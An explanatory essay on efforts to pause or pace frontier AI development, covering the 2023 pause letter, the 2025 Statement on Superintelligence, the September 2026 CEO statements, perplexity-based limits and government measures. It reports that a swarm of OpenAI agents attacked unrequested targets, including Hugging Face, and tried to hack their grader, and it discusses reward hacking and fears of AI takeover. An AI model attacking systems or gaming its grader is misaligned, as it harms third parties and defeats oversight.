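No lab announced a pause. Altman said the letter calling for a pause lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. Musk is the clearest example of someone who wanted a pause but thought it was unrealistic and started a competing lab instead. He had already registered xAI before he signed the letter. That July he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI was going to build its own AI.

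The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* covers an essay that Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published two months after the letter. The three OpenAI leaders argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because the cost of building it falls every year, more people keep joining in, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They wrote that even a global surveillance regime might fail to prevent it. But they treated the pace as negotiable, suggesting that the leading developers could agree to limit how much capability grows each year.

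### Would a pause have done any good?

Some critics thought a pause would do harm even if everyone obeyed it. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that safety researchers need advanced models to test their ideas on, that a pause would push development towards less careful countries, and that progress would leap forward when it ended.

By a rough calculation from the rates given earlier, effective compute grows almost 16-fold a year, or about fourfold in six months. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, labs could afterwards jump straight to the models they would have reached anyway. They would have lost no time and would have skipped the intermediate models that might have given a warning. This assumes that the pause slows only the largest training runs. If labs also learn by building big models, or if investors spend less while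 they wait, some of the delay is permanent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the day couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he says, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models a gold mine for such research and thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

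He has a good point about experiments, but a pause has other uses. In July 2026 the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. People could have started building those tools during a pause in 2023, when far less money was at stake.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's next large campaign sought a narrower and potentially much longer restriction. The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It did not cover existing AI. It also addressed the old question of what would happen when a pause ran out, because the prohibition would depend on those conditions and had no end date.

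More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of China's best-known computer scientists, also signed, which weakens the claim that nobody in China would consider stopping, though they don't speak for the Chinese government. None of the chief executives of the leading American labs signed.

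Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought a ban would be dangerous in practice. He argued that someone would have to show that superintelligence was safe, which might mean building it in an officially approved institution, and that institution would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the statement, said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone went ahead. Their underlying disagreement was about whether weaker systems could provide evidence that superintelligence would be safe, and that question remains unsettled.

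Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, directly disputed the claim of inevitability. He told NBC News that AI companies and the economic system behind them had chosen this path, and that hardly anyone else had been asked. The US government moved in the other direction in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

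### Nine hours in September 2026

By the following summer, people inside the labs were asking for help to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the employees' statement because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Researchers at rival labs may each privately want to slow down but assume the others don't, and a public list of names makes that assumption harder to maintain.

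The chief executives followed on 12 September. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

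He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

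This is much less than the 2023 letter asked for. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that progress would "still seem fast". He also wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He hoped to gain a year or two, but if the lead is only several months, the second step can't gain that much time, and the plan needs either China's agreement or tighter chip controls to lengthen the lead.

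Trump rejected the idea the next day. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that he said a day later that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

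Trump doubted the danger and wanted to win, but he did not say that superintelligence was coming whatever anyone did. People can therefore use a race argument to block a slowdown without holding any particular belief about superintelligence.

Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefited China. Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*), and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, but together they show how little trust there is to build an agreement on.

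David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for a slowdown was either an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of that distrust. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He therefore thinks governments should set the pace, rather than a company that was then preparing to sell its shares.

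The companies have passed part of Sacks's test. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and postponed a training run, and OpenAI shelved a model. But both delays were short, and neither company needed the other's consent.

### When the builders began to talk of choices

In 2023 Altman and Brockman wrote that trying to stop superintelligence might not even work. In June 2025 Altman wrote that humanity was past the event horizon. On 30 November 2026 he and Brockman wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that "we must make deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build", and that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

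Fear probably explains part of the change, since the agents' attacks and the faster progress were both new, but the politics had changed too. Berkowitz points out that the chief executives spoke 51 days before the midterm elections, while legislators were pleading to stay in Washington and act. Berkowitz adds that slowing down voluntarily may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and a limit that the labs helped design would suit them better.

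The lab leaders have not given up on building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative" to keep making AI smarter, and Amodei still says that stopping is infeasible. They now describe mainly the speed of development as a choice. This is close to what OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, except that they have now proposed a number to measure the speed by.

### A limit based on prediction

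Under OpenAI's proposal, labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would loosen that limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one fragment at a time and gives a probability, *p*, to the fragment that actually comes next. Then:

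loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, so a small drop in perplexity can accompany a very large gain in ability.

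Labs could also reach a limit quickly. At the rate METR calculated for OpenAI's recent models, loss falls by another 0.05 in about four months, compared with more than two years at the older rate.

The measure doesn't saturate the way an exam does when models approach full marks, and it captures better algorithms as well as bigger computers. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks it is much better for this purpose than a limit on computing power alone, which would miss gains in efficiency. Pachocki, who first proposed the measure, admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. He did it anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent, which is a small departure from the logic of a race.

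On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve and offered to collaborate. He agrees that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he has three objections to using loss as the limit.

A limit based on loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so such a limit would treat them the same. But Anthropic's capability index gives GPT-4o a score of 127 and o1 a score of 142.5.

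It is also easy to game. A lab close to its limit could keep some useful text out of the first stage of training and add it later, when the official score no longer changes. Each lab also tests on its own private code, so a score of 0.80 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.80 at Anthropic. A common test would fix that if someone independent kept it secret.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on the first stage would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so the model may learn to get the reward without doing what its designers wanted. The agents that tried to hack their grader were attempting something like this. So a badly chosen limit could slow one part of AI development and make the rest less safe.

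These objections apply to a limit based on loss alone. A limit could combine loss with tests of finished models, and Kaplan wants evaluators inside the labs to check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

The larger gap is enforcement. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point", but he and his rivals have yet to agree on one.

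### What governments have agreed to

Governments have responded mostly with promises. Some of these could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but only one proposal would let a government limit the speed of development.

| Measure | What it does | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Commits companies to internal safety teams and outside auditors | No. Companies signed voluntarily |
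| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No |
| SAFE AI Act, US Congress | Would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Not now. It is a discussion draft, but would bind companies if passed |
| "Manchester Compact", planned for 2027 | Would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks | No. Britain has only announced it |

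Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September, about two weeks after dismissing the warnings. According to Reuters, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have until 31 December to form the safety teams and hire the auditors. In his November essay, Amodei also welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after President Xi Jinping's state visit. Neither measure slows development, but an agreement on pace would need measures like these, and even they had looked unlikely in mid-September. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) had expected little global cooperation before a major incident.

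The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Transformer reported in early December that the bill had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measures, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times in that period, growing 32-fold. At least one lab leader, Amodei, has likewise asked for a binding rule of this kind in an essay calling for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

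Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to negotiate the Manchester Compact. He has warned that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction, but he wants international principles before a dedicated British law. If every country waits for the others, AI development could look inevitable.

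California, New York and the European Union have binding laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws limits how fast companies may develop it.

### Resignation or mobilisation

The timing of these campaigns suggests that believing superintelligence is close can make people act rather than give up. The pause letter followed GPT-4. The employees spoke up when their companies thought they might soon automate AI research, and Amodei spoke up when he concluded that this automation had begun. Jacob Coxon resigned and warned of extinction days before the chief executives made their statements, and Congress suddenly took an interest.

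Nobody can separate the effect of shorter timelines from the effects of other events at the time. AI agents had carried out real attacks, an election was approaching, and data centres were already unpopular. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by the end of September, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

Campaigners had reason to doubt that warnings of extinction would mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers accept that existential risk is real and offer three reasons why talking about it fails: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect an AI takeover to their own lives.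 Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of famous open letters, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

A larger British experiment gave a similar result. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, and published the results in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. The two studies had different results for jobs, but extinction came last in both.

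These tests compare topics, so they don't show how people respond when told that superintelligence is near but avoidable, or near and unstoppable. They also predate September 2026, by which time the public had a real attack by AI agents to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that people respond to dangers they can picture, so the message may have worked better by then.

A three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, used warnings about extinction to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Legislators can do something about superintelligence, whereas an ordinary reader may not see what to do next.

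Resignation seems most common among people who could slow AI directly but doubt that their rivals would. Musk's decision to build after calling for a pause fits that pattern, and so does Coxon's description of his colleagues. These people were concerned, and the public endorsements of September gave them some of the confidence in one another that they had lacked.

People who may never think about superintelligence have been obstructing the data centres it would need. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned American data centres in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Companies can often build elsewhere, so the industry loses less than those totals. In February 2026, about 300 people attended the largest protest yet held by PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people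 in one small Pennsylvania town signed a petition against a data centre, which was never built.
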